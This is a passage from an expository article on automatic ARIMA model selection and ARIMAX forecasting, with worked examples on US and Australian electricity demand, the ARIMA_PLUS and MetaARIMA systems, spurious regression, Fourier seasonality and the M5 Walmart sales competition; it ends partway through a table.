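Here L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 if not, and T is the number of values after differencing. The extra 1 counts the error variance, which is also estimated.

In a long series, a useless coefficient lowers −2 log L by about 1 on average because it fits chance patterns, but raises it by about 1 on new data. The AIC therefore adds a penalty of 2 per coefficient. In a short series, a useless coefficient worsens the fit to new data more, so the AICc adds a larger penalty.

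### A search on American electricity generation

Hyndman and Khandakar applied the algorithm to US net electricity generation from 1949 to 2003, a series of 55 yearly values in billions of kilowatt-hours. It selected an ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant, and we can work out from the search rules how it reached that model.

With d = 1, the search started with (2,1,2), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), each with a constant. It moves only to models with lower scores, so it can never return to one it has left. Since it ended at (2,1,2) with a constant, that model must have had the lowest score of the four starting models and a lower score than all its neighbours. These were (1,1,2), (3,1,2), (2,1,1), (2,1,3), (1,1,1), (1,1,3), (3,1,1), (3,1,3), and (2,1,2) without a constant. The search therefore needed about 13 fits, out of 72 possible models with p and q up to 5.

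The selected model has a log-likelihood of −283.34, so −2 log L is 566.7. It has six parameters: two past-value coefficients, two past-error coefficients, the constant and the error variance. These add 12 points, for an AIC of 578.7. The small-sample correction adds 2 × 6 × 7 ÷ (54 − 7) = 1.8, for an AICc of 580.5. The total penalty is 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for a random walk with drift, so the four extra coefficients must have lowered −2 log L by more than 9.5.

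The AICc cannot be used to choose d, because the scores for different values of d measure the fit to different data. Differencing once gives yearly changes, and differencing again gives changes of those changes. The second difference also leaves 53 values instead of 54. Since the 54 yearly changes contribute an average of 566.7 ÷ 54 = 10.5 points each, losing one value lowers the score by about 10 points even if the forecasts are no better. Using a diffuse prior makes the likelihoods comparable, but Hyndman and Khandakar found that choosing d this way tends to produce too many differences.

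The chosen model's forecasts are odd. They are 3,969 for 2004, 3,970 for 2005, 4,097 for 2006 and 4,112 for 2007, so generation barely grows in one year and jumps in the next. An analyst would ask whether electricity demand really has a two-year cycle. An exponential smoothing model, chosen automatically for the same data, forecasts steady growth of 52 a year. Its 95 per cent interval for 2013 is nearly four times as wide, running from 3,012 to 5,730, compared with 4,172 to 4,887 for ARIMA. Its AICc of 635.3 cannot be compared with ARIMA's 580.5 because the two likelihoods are calculated differently.

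### What the user still has to do

The user still has to plot the data before running the search. If a firm wins a large customer and its sales jump permanently, the KPSS test can wrongly indicate a unit root. A plot makes the jump obvious, and the user can then model it directly.

The user also has to choose any transformation in the 2008 method. Hyndman and Khandakar took logarithms of the number of monthly visitors to Australia before running the search, but left the electricity series and two others unchanged.

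Afterwards, the user should check the residuals. The AICc only ranks the candidates, so the best of them may still leave autocorrelation that a Ljung–Box test would detect. If so, the user can widen the search. The course slides *ARIMA Models* show how to make R try every combination and calculate exact likelihoods instead of faster approximations.

Different programs can give different answers for the same data. R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025) describes fitting auto.arima to electricity-use data, then trying the newer R package fable and being "very surprised by the results". The two packages can also report the same model differently. According to R Documentation's *ARIMA*, fable reports the constant c, while the older package reports the mean. For the AR(1) example in the background section, these would be 30 and 100. Fable also needs at least two full seasons of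 data to fit a seasonal model, and otherwise fits a non-seasonal one with a warning.

Some software leaves more of the choice to the user. In Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model*, the user sets the differencing, and the program fits every combination of p and q within the chosen limits and selects the model with the lowest AICc.

### ARIMA_PLUS: one model per series in a data warehouse

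A retailer with millions of products cannot have an analyst plot the sales of each one. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google automated more of the analyst's work in BigQuery, its cloud service for storing and querying large data sets. A user writes a short database query, and the system fits a separate model to each series.

ARIMA_PLUS does not fit one large seasonal model. It removes one component at a time and uses ARIMA only for what is left:

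1. It puts the data on a regular time grid.
2. It fills in missing values.
3. It estimates and removes holiday effects.
4. It removes isolated spikes and dips.
5. It estimates and removes seasonal patterns.
6. It adjusts for lasting changes in level or slope.
7. It fits a non-seasonal ARIMA model to the remaining trend and forecasts it.
8. It adds the seasonal patterns back.
9. It adds the holiday effects back.

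The system adjusts for holidays before it removes spikes because it might otherwise discard Christmas sales as an anomaly. To estimate a holiday's effect, it interpolates what the values would have been without the holiday and subtracts them from the actual ones. It then smooths the differences across years. Each day of a long holiday has its own effect, so Black Friday can differ from Thanksgiving Day.

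To find spikes, the system runs exponential smoothing over the series both forwards and backwards. A one-day spike lies far above the smoothed values in both directions. But with a lasting jump, the forward pass is too low just after the change and the backward pass is too high just before it. The system removes the spike in step 4 and leaves the jump for step 6, where it shifts the older data to match the recent level.

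For seasonality, it uses a smoothing method called STL, which can handle weekly, monthly and yearly patterns in the same series. It can also let a pattern change over time by forecasting the Monday effect, the Tuesday effect and so on separately. Cheng and colleagues avoided seasonal ARIMA because fitting it takes too much time and memory. Makridakis and Hibon's 1997 results suggest that avoiding it sacrifices little accuracy.

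Removing anomalies before forecasting can erase events that recur. In one example, the system forecast daily views of Wikipedia's page on Google I/O, an annual conference for software developers. It had removed most of the spikes from earlier years as anomalies, so its forecast for May 2022 contained only a small hump, far below the actual peak. The system cannot identify such recurring events by itself, but users can supply their own list of events.

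Prediction intervals have a similar weakness. They make little allowance for new spikes or level changes, because the system removes past ones from the history before calculating the intervals from the trend model's residual variance.

### How accurate is ARIMA_PLUS?

Cheng and colleagues tested the default settings on all 42 data sets of the Monash forecasting repository, a public collection that includes M1, M3 and M4. They compared the MASE with published results for statistical methods and neural networks on 41 of the data sets. The default settings had the lowest geometric mean MASE, and Cheng and colleagues report that they were 17 per cent more accurate than the second-best model. The default settings ranked first on 11 data sets and in the top five on 19.

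The 17 per cent lead is fragile because a geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. On the sunspot data, a single series, ARIMA_PLUS had a MASE of 0.00173. A rival with a MASE of 0.1 on that series and identical scores on the other 40 data sets would have a geometric mean 10 per cent higher. ARIMA_PLUS also came first on average rank, which is less sensitive to such extremes, with 8.5 against 9.6 for the next model. But a rank of 8.5 means that seven or eight other models did better on a typical data set. ARIMA_PLUS is a good default, but a firm with one kind of data may well find something more accurate. The tests covered only point forecasts, so they didn't measure how often the prediction intervals contain the outcome.

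Two experiments measured how model settings affect accuracy and computing time. Raising the limit on p + q above its default of 2 made fitting much slower and the forecasts slightly less accurate. Raising the limit on the number of recent values used for the trend model from 128 to 2,048 (the default is 1,024) reduced the MASE by only 1.86 per cent and increased the training time by about 58 per cent.

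### One hundred million series in an hour and a half

Cheng and colleagues tested speed by duplicating Iowa liquor sales data until they had 100 million series. BigQuery processed them in 1.5 hours, or more than 18,000 series per second, using 5,000 slots, its units of computing capacity. That is about 0.27 seconds of one slot's time per series.

This speed depended on limiting the trend model to the last 32 values of each series, instead of the default 1,024. Cheng and colleagues expected little loss of accuracy, but the comparison they report starts at 128 values, so it doesn't cover the 32-value limit. The run shows that the system can produce 100 million forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they were good.

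Since each series has its own model, the work divides easily among machines. Five million series took less time than one million because the larger data set was split into more parts and processed on more machines at once.

### MetaARIMA: learning from other series

Both auto.arima and ARIMA_PLUS start from scratch with every series. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) instead used results from other series to predict which ARIMA orders would suit a new one. They fitted up to 400 models to each of 95,000 series from the M4 competition, about 30 million fits in all, and recorded how well each model forecast held-out values.

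They then described every series by 42 numbers, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and trained a machine-learning model to predict from these which orders would forecast well. Its target was whether an ARIMA model ranked in the best quarter for that series, rather than first, because many ARIMA models forecast almost equally well and which one ranks first is largely chance.

For a new series, MetaARIMA draws up a shortlist of 25 models. It begins with the one that has the highest predicted score and then adds models with the highest value of

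0.75 × predicted score − 0.25 × highest correlation with a model already chosen

The correlation measures whether two models tended to have large errors on the same M4 series. Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.95, and another has a score of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4. Their values are 0.36 and 0.43, so the second joins the shortlist first, as the variety it adds outweighs its lower score.

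MetaARIMA then tests the shortlisted models on the new series in rounds. With monthly data, it fits all 25 to the latest 48 values and keeps the 12 with the lowest AICc. Each later round doubles the number of values and halves the list, to six, three and finally one. MetaARIMA then refits the last model to the whole series.

MetaARIMA compares AICc scores between models with different d and D, which Hyndman and Khandakar warned against. In a 48-month window, seasonal differencing leaves only 36 values to fit, so the scores are based on different data. Choosing d and D separately from the other orders might therefore improve MetaARIMA further.

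### Where MetaARIMA won and lost

Cerqueira and colleagues tested the method on M1, M3 and a collection of tourism series, none of which they had used for training. The table shows the average MASE, with the best result in each row in bold. Automatic ARIMA is Nixtla's version, and Theta is an automatic version of the method that won M3.

| Data | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | ETS | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
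| M1 monthly | **0.871** | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.923 |
| M1 quarterly | 1.703 | 1.688 | **1.661** | 1.667 |
| M1 yearly | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 | **3.659** |
| M3 monthly | **0.714** | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| M3 quarterly | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 | **1.119** |
| M3 yearly | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 | **2.610** |
| Tourism monthly | **1.166** | 1.217 | 1.257 | 1.435 |
| Tourism quarterly | **1.495** | 1.618 | 1.599 | 1.648 |
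| Tourism yearly | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 | **3.448** |

MetaARIMA beat automatic ARIMA on seven of the nine data sets, by 1 to 8 per cent, and lost narrowly on quarterly and yearly M1. It was the best method on all the monthly data. Its error was higher than Theta's on every yearly data set, by 18 per cent on M3. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that short yearly series contain too little information for the method, and that it has fewer models to choose from because only 50 are non-seasonal.

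For the monthly data, they also tested three pretrained forecasting models, which are large neural networks trained on many series and applied to new ones without being fitted to them.

| Data | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.871 | 0.916 | **0.867** | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| M3 monthly | 0.714 | 0.737 | **0.693** | 0.694 | 0.723 |
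| Tourism monthly | **1.166** | 1.217 | **1.166** | 1.250 | 1.359 |

Amazon's Chronos-2 was the most accurate model overall, although MetaARIMA tied with it on the tourism data and was close on M1. On M3, MetaARIMA was less accurate than both Chronos-2 and Moirai 2. Automatic ARIMA's errors were 4 to 6 per cent higher than Chronos-2's, so better order selection removed much of the difference on two of the three data sets.

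Cerqueira and colleagues also report that MetaARIMA needs less computation for each new series. On monthly M3, they counted 4.8 million observations processed, 66 per cent fewer than the 14.1 million for automatic ARIMA. But the automatic ARIMA figure is exactly 94 times the number of training observations, so it assumes 94 model fits for every series. That is the maximum under the default settings of sktime, a Python forecasting library, and a search that stops after one round of variations needs at most 21. MetaARIMA's total equals about 32 passes through the data, so it saves computation only where the stepwise search would have fitted more than about 32 models. This total excludes the 30 million fits used to train MetaARIMA, though a firm that uses the published model does not have to repeat them.

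### What past fit misses

Models get a better AICc when they predict well one period ahead within the data used to fit them. That accuracy is a poor guide to how well they forecast a year ahead, as it was with Nau's two models of weekly sales.

Searching more models doesn't solve this problem, because a larger set also contains more models that fit well by luck. This may be why a higher limit on p + q made ARIMA_PLUS slightly less accurate. MetaARIMA's forecasts improved as the shortlist grew from 5 models to about 30, then got worse as it grew further. They were also worse when all the candidates were compared on the full history from the start, instead of on recent data first.

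An alternative way to choose a model is to hold back the last year of data, forecast it with every candidate and keep the most accurate. Hyndman and Khandakar considered this unreliable for a single series because there are often too few test errors, and they thought a penalised measure of past fit usually worked better. One unusual year could decide the choice. MetaARIMA reduces this problem by learning from test errors on 95,000 series, where the unusual years largely average out.

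That experience helps only if the new series resembles the old ones. Even the orders with the best average rank on monthly data were among the worst for some series. Cerqueira and colleagues expect their recommendations to be less reliable for financial data and for sales of products that sell only occasionally. They suggest retraining the method on series of the same kind.

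## Electricity demand and temperature: adding outside variables

The airline model's worst forecast for 1960 was probably due to the date of Easter, which no choice of p, d and q can account for. An ARIMAX model adds outside variables such as holidays, prices or the weather to an ARIMA model. The X stands for "exogenous", meaning from outside. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook illustrates the method with daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, in 2014. Demand rises on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of air conditioning, and it falls at weekends and on public holidays.

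### Three models with one name

Forecasters use the name ARIMAX for at least three different models. The most common is a regression with ARIMA errors. With one outside variable, x(t), it consists of two equations:

y(t) = β0 + β x(t) + n(t)

φ(B)(1 − B)^d n(t) = θ(B) e(t)

The term n(t) is the part of y(t) that the regression leaves unexplained. An ordinary regression assumes that n(t) is white noise, but in this model n(t) follows an ARIMA model and only e(t) is white noise. If x(t) is one unit higher, y(t) is β units higher in the same period.

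An ARMAX model instead puts x(t) in the same equation as the past values of y:

y(t) = β x(t) + φ1 y(t−1) + … + φp y(t−p) + e(t) + θ1 e(t−1) + … + θq e(t−q)

In an ARMAX model, β is only the immediate effect of x. Suppose β is 10 and the model includes one past value of y, with a coefficient of 0.7. If x rises by one unit for a single day, y rises by 10 that day, 7 the next day and 4.9 the day after, because each day's value affects the next. If x rises by one unit permanently, y eventually rises by 10 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 33.3. In a regression with ARIMA errors and the same β, y would rise by 10 in both cases, and only for as long as x stayed higher. *Dynamic regression and “ARIMAX” models* treats the ARMAX coefficient as hard to interpret because the effect of x depends on the φ's as well as on β.

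A transfer function model gives each delay its own coefficient:

y(t) = a + ν0 x(t) + ν1 x(t−1) + … + νk x(t−k) + n(t)

This suits causes that take time to work, such as advertising. If the effect lasts for many periods, the analyst can use fewer coefficients by writing it as a ratio of two short polynomials. For example, 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5B) applied to x(t) gives effects of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on in successive periods from two coefficients. ARMAX is the special case in which the effects of x and of past errors fade according to the same φ's.

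Hyndman tried to clear up the confusion in a note reposted on R-bloggers as *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010). In R, arima() and auto.arima() fit regressions with ARIMA errors, while arimax(), from another package, fits transfer functions. Hyndman also warned that R had a bug at the time and did not difference the data before estimating the regression coefficients, even when the errors needed differencing. R-bloggers' *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024) still found the software confusing. A user therefore has to check which equation the program fits before interpreting β.

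### Why ordinary regression misleads

If demand is unusually high today for the temperature, it will probably be unusually high tomorrow too. An ordinary regression ignores this and treats 365 days as independent observations. *9.1 Estimation*, a section of the textbook, explains that the significance tests are then wrong and usually make irrelevant variables look important. The coefficients are also less accurate than they could be.

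Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, cite a formula that shows the size of the problem. For two unrelated AR(1) series with coefficients φ and φ*, the sample correlation has a variance of about

(1/T) × (1 + φφ*) ÷ (1 − φφ*)

where T is the number of observations. For white noise this is 1/T. If both coefficients are 0.8, it is 1.64 ÷ 0.36 = 4.6 times as large, so a year of daily data is worth only about 80 independent days.

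The problem is worse with random walks. Granger and Newbold simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each with 50 values, and regressed one on the other. By the usual test, the relationship was significant at the 5 per cent level in about three-quarters of the pairs. They estimated that a coefficient would have to be 11.2 reported standard errors from zero, rather than the usual 2, to count as significant. When they used five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, 96 of 100 regressions were significant, and on average they appeared to explain 59 per cent of the variation.

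Giles (2015), in *Illustrating spurious regressions*, points out that a larger sample makes the problem of spurious regression worse. A regression between nonstationary series is not spurious if the series are cointegrated, meaning that they drift together so that the regression's errors are stationary.

Differencing removes most of the false relationships. When Granger and Newbold regressed the changes in the random walks instead of their levels, only 2 to 10 per cent of the regressions were significant, close to the intended 5 per cent. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and another spending variable for 1947–1962. It appeared to explain 99 per cent of the variation in the levels but none of the variation in the changes.

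A regression with ARIMA errors includes this remedy. If d = 1, subtracting the previous period's equation gives

y(t) − y(t−1) = β [x(t) − x(t−1)] + n(t) − n(t−1)

so the software differences every variable in the regression. The autoregressive and moving-average terms then deal with the autocorrelation that is left. They are needed because differencing alone may not be enough. In another of Granger and Newbold's simulations, the changes were moving averages, and the tests still found false relationships about twice as often as they should have.

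### Fitting the Victorian data

The textbook's regression uses each day's maximum temperature T(t), its square, and an indicator W(t) that equals 1 on working days and 0 at weekends and on public holidays. The square allows demand to rise in both cold and hot weather. The automatic search described in the previous section chooses the orders of the ARIMA errors. The University of New Mexico's *Dynamic regression models*, a set of slides based on the textbook, gives this fit, with demand in gigawatt-hours (GWh):

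demand(t) = −7.947 T(t) + 0.1865 T(t)² + 31.825 W(t) + n(t)

The errors n(t) follow a (2,1,2)(0,0,2)7 model, where the 7 is the weekly seasonal period. Differencing removes the constant.

Demand is lowest at 7.947 ÷ (2 × 0.1865) = 21.3°C, where the temperature curve turns. It is 24 GWh above that minimum at 10°C and 35 GWh above it at 35°C. A working day adds about 32 GWh at any temperature. All three regression coefficients are estimated precisely. The working-day effect, for instance, has a standard error of only 1.0 GWh.

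The coefficients of the error model are much less certain. The two ordinary past values have coefficients of 1.15 and −0.28, with standard errors of 0.63 and 0.48. Factoring the polynomials shows why:

(1 − 0.81B)(1 − 0.34B)(1 − B) n(t) = (1 − 0.96B)(1 − 0.42B) × weekly terms × e(t)

The factors containing 0.34 and 0.42 nearly cancel, and so do 1 − B and 1 − 0.96B. Apart from the weekly terms, this leaves something close to an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8, so a simpler error model might have fitted almost as well.

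The residuals fail the Ljung–Box test, with a statistic of 38.1 over 14 days against a critical value of 15.5. In an earlier edition of the textbook, the selected model had two weekly past values instead of two weekly past errors, and its residuals failed too. That edition's section *9.3 Forecasting* warns that the prediction intervals may therefore be inaccurate. The residuals may fail because the model uses only the same day's temperature, although people and buildings take time to respond to a cold spell or a heatwave.

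### Forecasting demand without knowing the temperature

To forecast demand, the analyst forecasts the regression part and the ARIMA part separately and adds them. The slides give an example for 1 January 2015, a public holiday, with an assumed maximum temperature of 26°C. The regression part is −7.947 × 26 + 0.1865 × 26² ≈ −81 GWh, and the ARIMA part, which contains the general level of demand, is about 242 GWh. The forecast is therefore 161 GWh, with a 95 per cent interval from 147 to 175 GWh.

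The interval is valid only if the temperature is 26°C. At 36°C the same model would forecast 197 GWh, far outside the interval. The textbook's forecasts for the following two weeks also assume 26°C every day, so they show what would happen in that scenario.

A genuine, or ex ante, forecast uses only information available when it is made, so it needs predicted temperatures. An ex post forecast uses the actual temperatures, recorded later, but no demand data from the period being forecast. *5.6 Forecasting with regression* explains that comparing the two helps to separate errors in the predicted temperatures from errors in the demand model. Published accuracy figures can be misleading if they come from ex post forecasts, because no one planning next week's electricity supply will have next week's temperatures.

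The effect of an error in the forecast temperature depends on the weather. The table applies the Victorian coefficients to days 2°C hotter than predicted.

| Predicted maximum | Demand above the minimum | Change if the day is 2°C hotter |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 24 GWh | −8 GWh |
| 21°C | 0 GWh | +1 GWh |
| 26°C | 4 GWh | +4 GWh |
| 35°C | 35 GWh | +11 GWh |

The largest errors come on very hot days, when a shortage of electricity would do most harm. If the errors in the temperature forecast are independent of the model's other errors, the total variance is roughly

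variance of e(t) + (change in demand per degree)² × variance of the temperature error

For one day ahead, the variance of e(t) is 48.8. At 35°C, demand changes by 5.1 GWh per degree. If temperature forecasts have a standard deviation of 2°C, the total forecast variance is 48.8 + 5.1² × 4 = 153. The 95 per cent interval should then be 24 GWh either side of the forecast, but the software reports 14 because it uses only the variance of e(t).

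The textbook's example of American consumer spending has the same problem. The model explains quarterly changes in spending by changes in income, and its forecasts use the past average rate of income growth for future quarters. The forecast intervals are narrower than those of a model without income because income explains some of the past variation in spending. But the average growth rate adds no information about the coming quarters, so the narrower intervals overstate the precision of the forecasts.

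### The cost of wrong weather forecasts in Spain

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica de España, forecasts daily demand with a regression with ARIMA errors. Every Wednesday it produces forecasts for the week that starts on Saturday, four to ten days ahead of the latest data. In *Forecasting from one day to one week ahead*, Cancelo, Espasa and Grafe (2007) compared the operator's forecasts for 2006 with forecasts recalculated using the actual weather.

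| Measure | Predicted weather | Actual weather |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE, normal weekdays | 2.34% | 1.65% |
| MAPE, holidays and other special weekdays | 2.63% | 2.06% |
| Days with an error above 5 per cent | 32 of 365 | 7 of 365 |

With perfect weather forecasts, the average error on normal weekdays would have been about 30 per cent smaller, and most of the large errors would have disappeared. The loss of accuracy from imperfect weather forecasts was negligible for Saturdays, four days ahead, and grew with the forecast horizon. Measuring how much the weather variables help overall would require comparing the model with one that leaves them out.

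The operator left out wind speed and humidity, although both affect demand, because it had no reliable forecasts of them. An outside variable that improves the fit to past data may not help with forecasting if its own future values can't be predicted reliably.

The Spanish model also describes temperature in more detail than the Victorian one. Maximum temperatures between 20°C and 24°C have no effect on demand. Above 24°C, demand rises in a straight line until 33°C and then stays level, because air conditioners can only use so much electricity. Demand for heating levels off below 9°C. The Victorian curve has no such limits, so it may overestimate demand on extreme days. The Spanish model also includes the temperatures of up to five previous days. For example, three days in a row at 26°C raise demand on the third day by 2.5 per cent.

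### Advertising and insurance quotes

A firm can avoid forecasting an outside variable if it sets the variable itself. One example in the textbook uses 40 months of data on an insurance company's television advertising and the number of quotes it gave. Some customers may ask for a quote only the month after seeing an advert, so the analyst has to decide how many months of advertising to include.

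*Chapter 10 Dynamic regression models*, a set of worked notes on the textbook, compares four versions on the same 37 months. The AICc is 68.3 with the current month's advertising only, 59.9 with the previous month added, 62.6 with two previous months and 65.0 with three. Refitting the best version to all the data gives

quotes(t) = 2.16 + 1.25 adverts(t) + 0.15 adverts(t−1) + n(t)

with ARIMA(1,0,2) errors. One extra unit of advertising therefore brings 1.25 extra units of quotes in the same month and 0.15 in the next, or 1.40 in total. The University of New Mexico slides use ARIMA(3,0,0) errors instead and obtain almost the same effects, 1.26 and 0.16. If the firm raised its monthly advertising from 8 to 10 units and kept it there, the forecast would eventually rise from 13.3 to 16.1.

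If advertising affected quotes only after two months, the firm could also forecast quotes two months ahead from advertising that had already appeared. Economists call such a variable a leading indicator. Without a leading indicator or planned values for the outside variable, the forecaster has to predict that variable, often with a separate ARIMA model. Giles (2013) warns that these predictions can be a major source of error.

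### When the effect changes or the cause responds

The insurance forecast for 10 units of advertising assumes that advertising causes the extra quotes. But the firm might also advertise more in months when it expects more customers. All three ARIMAX models let x influence y but leave out any effect of y, or of the firm's expectations about y, on x.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units in an ordinary week and would sell 150 in a holiday week without a promotion. A promotion adds 20 units, but the shop runs promotions in every holiday week and no others. A regression on promotions alone compares sales of 170 with sales of 100 and attributes all 70 extra units to the promotion. Its forecasts are accurate as long as the shop keeps to this schedule. If the manager tries a promotion in an ordinary week, the model forecasts 170 and the shop sells 120. Adding a holiday indicator would not help, because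 holidays and promotions always coincide in the past data. The shop would have to vary the timing of its promotions to measure their effect. Prices in retail data sets such as Walmart's present the same problem.

Even a genuine effect on demand can vary with the calendar. In Spain, demand responds to cold weather differently on normal weekdays and weekends, and the response is simpler in summer than in the rest of the year. The effect of a holiday also depends on the day of the week and the time of year. The operator's daily forecasts were worst in August, when much of Spain is on holiday, even though the model has indicators for the holiday period.

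The operator estimated the daily model on data from 1993 to March 2005 and used the same coefficients throughout 2006. If many households had bought air conditioners during those years, the coefficients would partly reflect how demand responded to heat before they had them. Using only recent data reduces this problem but leaves fewer hot days for estimating the effect of heat. An indicator variable can mark a sudden shock, as in the pandemic forecasts discussed later, but the forecaster must again assume its future values.

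### Daily, weekly and yearly patterns together

Half-hourly electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly seasonal patterns, with periods of 48, 336 and about 17,532 half-hours. A SARIMA model can include only one seasonal period, and a long one causes problems even on its own. R's ARIMA functions usually run out of memory when the period exceeds about 200, according to the OTexts textbook section *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression*. Seasonal differencing also makes little sense for daily data with a yearly pattern, because it compares each day with a single day a year earlier, which may have been unusual. *A Fourier-Based Dynamic Harmonic Regression Framework for Overcoming Computational Barriers* (Anirudh, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem of long seasonal periods using daily temperatures in Melbourne and, like the textbook, proposes dynamic harmonic regression instead.

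That alternative is to describe each pattern with waves, called Fourier terms, and include them in the regression as outside variables. For a seasonal period m, they are

sin(2πkt/m) and cos(2πkt/m), for k = 1, 2, …, K

The first pair of Fourier terms completes one wave per seasonal period, the second pair two, and so on. The coefficients set the height and timing of each wave. With three pairs (K = 3), six coefficients describe a smooth yearly pattern, whereas a separate effect for each day would need 364. The period need not be a whole number, which helps with weekly data because a year has about 52.18 weeks. The forecaster also knows the future values of Fourier terms exactly.

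A larger K allows a more irregular pattern. For monthly spending in Australian cafés and restaurants, the slides report an AICc of −615 with K = 1, −818 with K = 4 and −917 with K = 5. Raising K to 6, which is equivalent to using monthly dummy variables, lowers the AICc by less than one point. But for very long periods, minimising the AICc tends to give too many terms, so the textbook sets K by judgement.

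OTexts' *12.1 Complex seasonality* applies the method to the number of calls a North American bank received in each five-minute interval. The bank's day has 169 intervals and its five-day week has 845. The model uses ten pairs of waves for the day and four for the week, omitting the fifth weekly pair because it is identical to the first daily pair. With four ARMA coefficients and a constant, the model has 33 parameters, which is few for a series of more than 27,000 values.

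The same section fits a model to Victoria's half-hourly demand, with Fourier terms for the day, week and year, a working-day indicator, and a temperature effect whose slope changes at 18°C. Its residuals still contain a lot of predictable structure, and the textbook calls it "a crude model for a complicated process". One weakness is that an extra degree has the same effect at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. For forecasts up to three days ahead, the Spanish operator avoids this by fitting a separate model to each hour of the day. In 2006 the MAPE of its next-day forecasts was below 2 per cent for every hour.

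Fourier terms also assume that the seasonal pattern stays fixed, as Franses's monthly dummies did for the airline series. If the pattern changes, *12.1 Weekly, daily and sub-daily data* recommends TBATS, a method related to exponential smoothing whose seasonal waves can change over time. When outside variables such as temperature improve the forecasts, it recommends ARIMA with Fourier terms instead.

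## Walmart's product sales in the M5 competition: related series full of zeros

The Victorian electricity model forecasts a single series, but a retailer has to forecast thousands of related series at once, and many products sell nothing on most days. The M5 competition of 2020, the successor to M4, tested forecasting methods on this problem with Walmart sales data. Automatic ARIMA models did poorly when the organisers fitted one to each product in each store. A single ARIMA model of total sales did much better, but machine-learning models trained on many products together beat both.

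### The data and the score

*The M5 Accuracy competition*, the organisers' paper (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), describes daily unit sales of 3,049 food, household and hobby products at ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin from January 2011 to June 2016. Each product in each store has its own series, which gives 30,490 series. Adding these up by product, department, category, store and state gives 42,840 series in all, on 12 levels, with total sales at the top.

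Teams also received three kinds of outside information:

- the average price of each product in each store, week by week
- holidays and events, such as Mother's Day and the Super Bowl
- the days on which stores in each state accepted payments from SNAP, the federal food assistance programme.

The data had no separate promotion indicator, so forecasters had to infer promotions from price cuts. The organisers also treated the SNAP days as a kind of promotion.

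The task was to forecast each of the next 28 days. For each series, the error measure was the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE:

RMSSE = √(mean squared error of the 28 forecasts ÷ mean squared day-to-day change in the training data)

The RMSSE resembles the MASE but squares the errors. The overall score, the WRMSSE, weights each series by its dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data and gives all 12 levels equal weight. The single series of total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

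### How the ARIMA benchmarks did

The organisers ran 24 benchmark methods. For ARIMA, they used the Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm both bottom-up and top-down. The bottom-up version fits a separate model to each product in each store and adds up the forecasts. The top-down version fits one model to total sales and divides its forecasts among the products according to their shares of recent sales. The ARIMAX benchmark is also top-down and adds two outside variables, the number of states accepting SNAP payments that day and an indicator for special events.

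| Method | Total sales | Department in a store | Product in a store | All 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.967 | 1.764 | 1.253 | 1.752 |
| Croston's method | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Seasonal naive (same weekday) | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 0.856 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| ARIMAX, top-down | 0.374 | 0.787 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
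| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Winning team | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

The winner's score was 22 per cent lower than that of bottom-up exponential smoothing, the best benchmark, and 25 per cent lower than that of ARIMAX. Only 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing, while 35.8 per cent beat the seasonal naive forecast and 48.4 per cent beat the naive forecast. If every team had chosen its best submission, 12.2 per cent would have beaten exponential smoothing. Many teams therefore misjudged which of their models would forecast best.

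Makridakis and colleagues do not report how many teams beat the ARIMA benchmarks, but the scores imply a range for each. Top-down ARIMA and ARIMAX both scored between exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast, so between 7.5 and 35.8 per cent of teams beat each of them. Bottom-up ARIMA did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, and between 35.8 and 48.4 per cent of teams beat it.

### Why zeros cause trouble

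Forecasters call demand intermittent when it is zero in many periods. Most of the M5 series are intermittent, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, found that 56 per cent of product-store days in their M5 test periods had no sales.

Suppose a product sells nothing on six of ten typical days, one unit on one day, two units on two days and five units on one day. The mean is 1 unit a day and the standard deviation is 1.55. An ARIMA model with normal errors would give a 95 per cent interval from −2.0 to 4.0. It would put the probability of negative sales at 26 per cent, although they are impossible if the store records returns separately. Raising the lower limit to zero hides this problem, but sales of five units, which occur one day in ten, still fall above the upper limit. Logarithms don't help because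 the logarithm of zero is undefined.

In a parallel competition, teams forecast the whole range of possible sales. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes the sixth-placed entry, which beat the ARIMA benchmark at every level and quantile. Machine learning alone does not remove the difficulty of forecasting series full of zeros. When Iyer and Dabbeeru built ranges around their models' forecasts from past errors, the ranges understated the chance of a period without sales. Each product's share of zero-sale periods over the previous year predicted that chance better on eight of nine data sets.

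### The best forecast depends on the error measure

For the same product, compare a forecast of zero with a forecast of one unit every day:

| Daily forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
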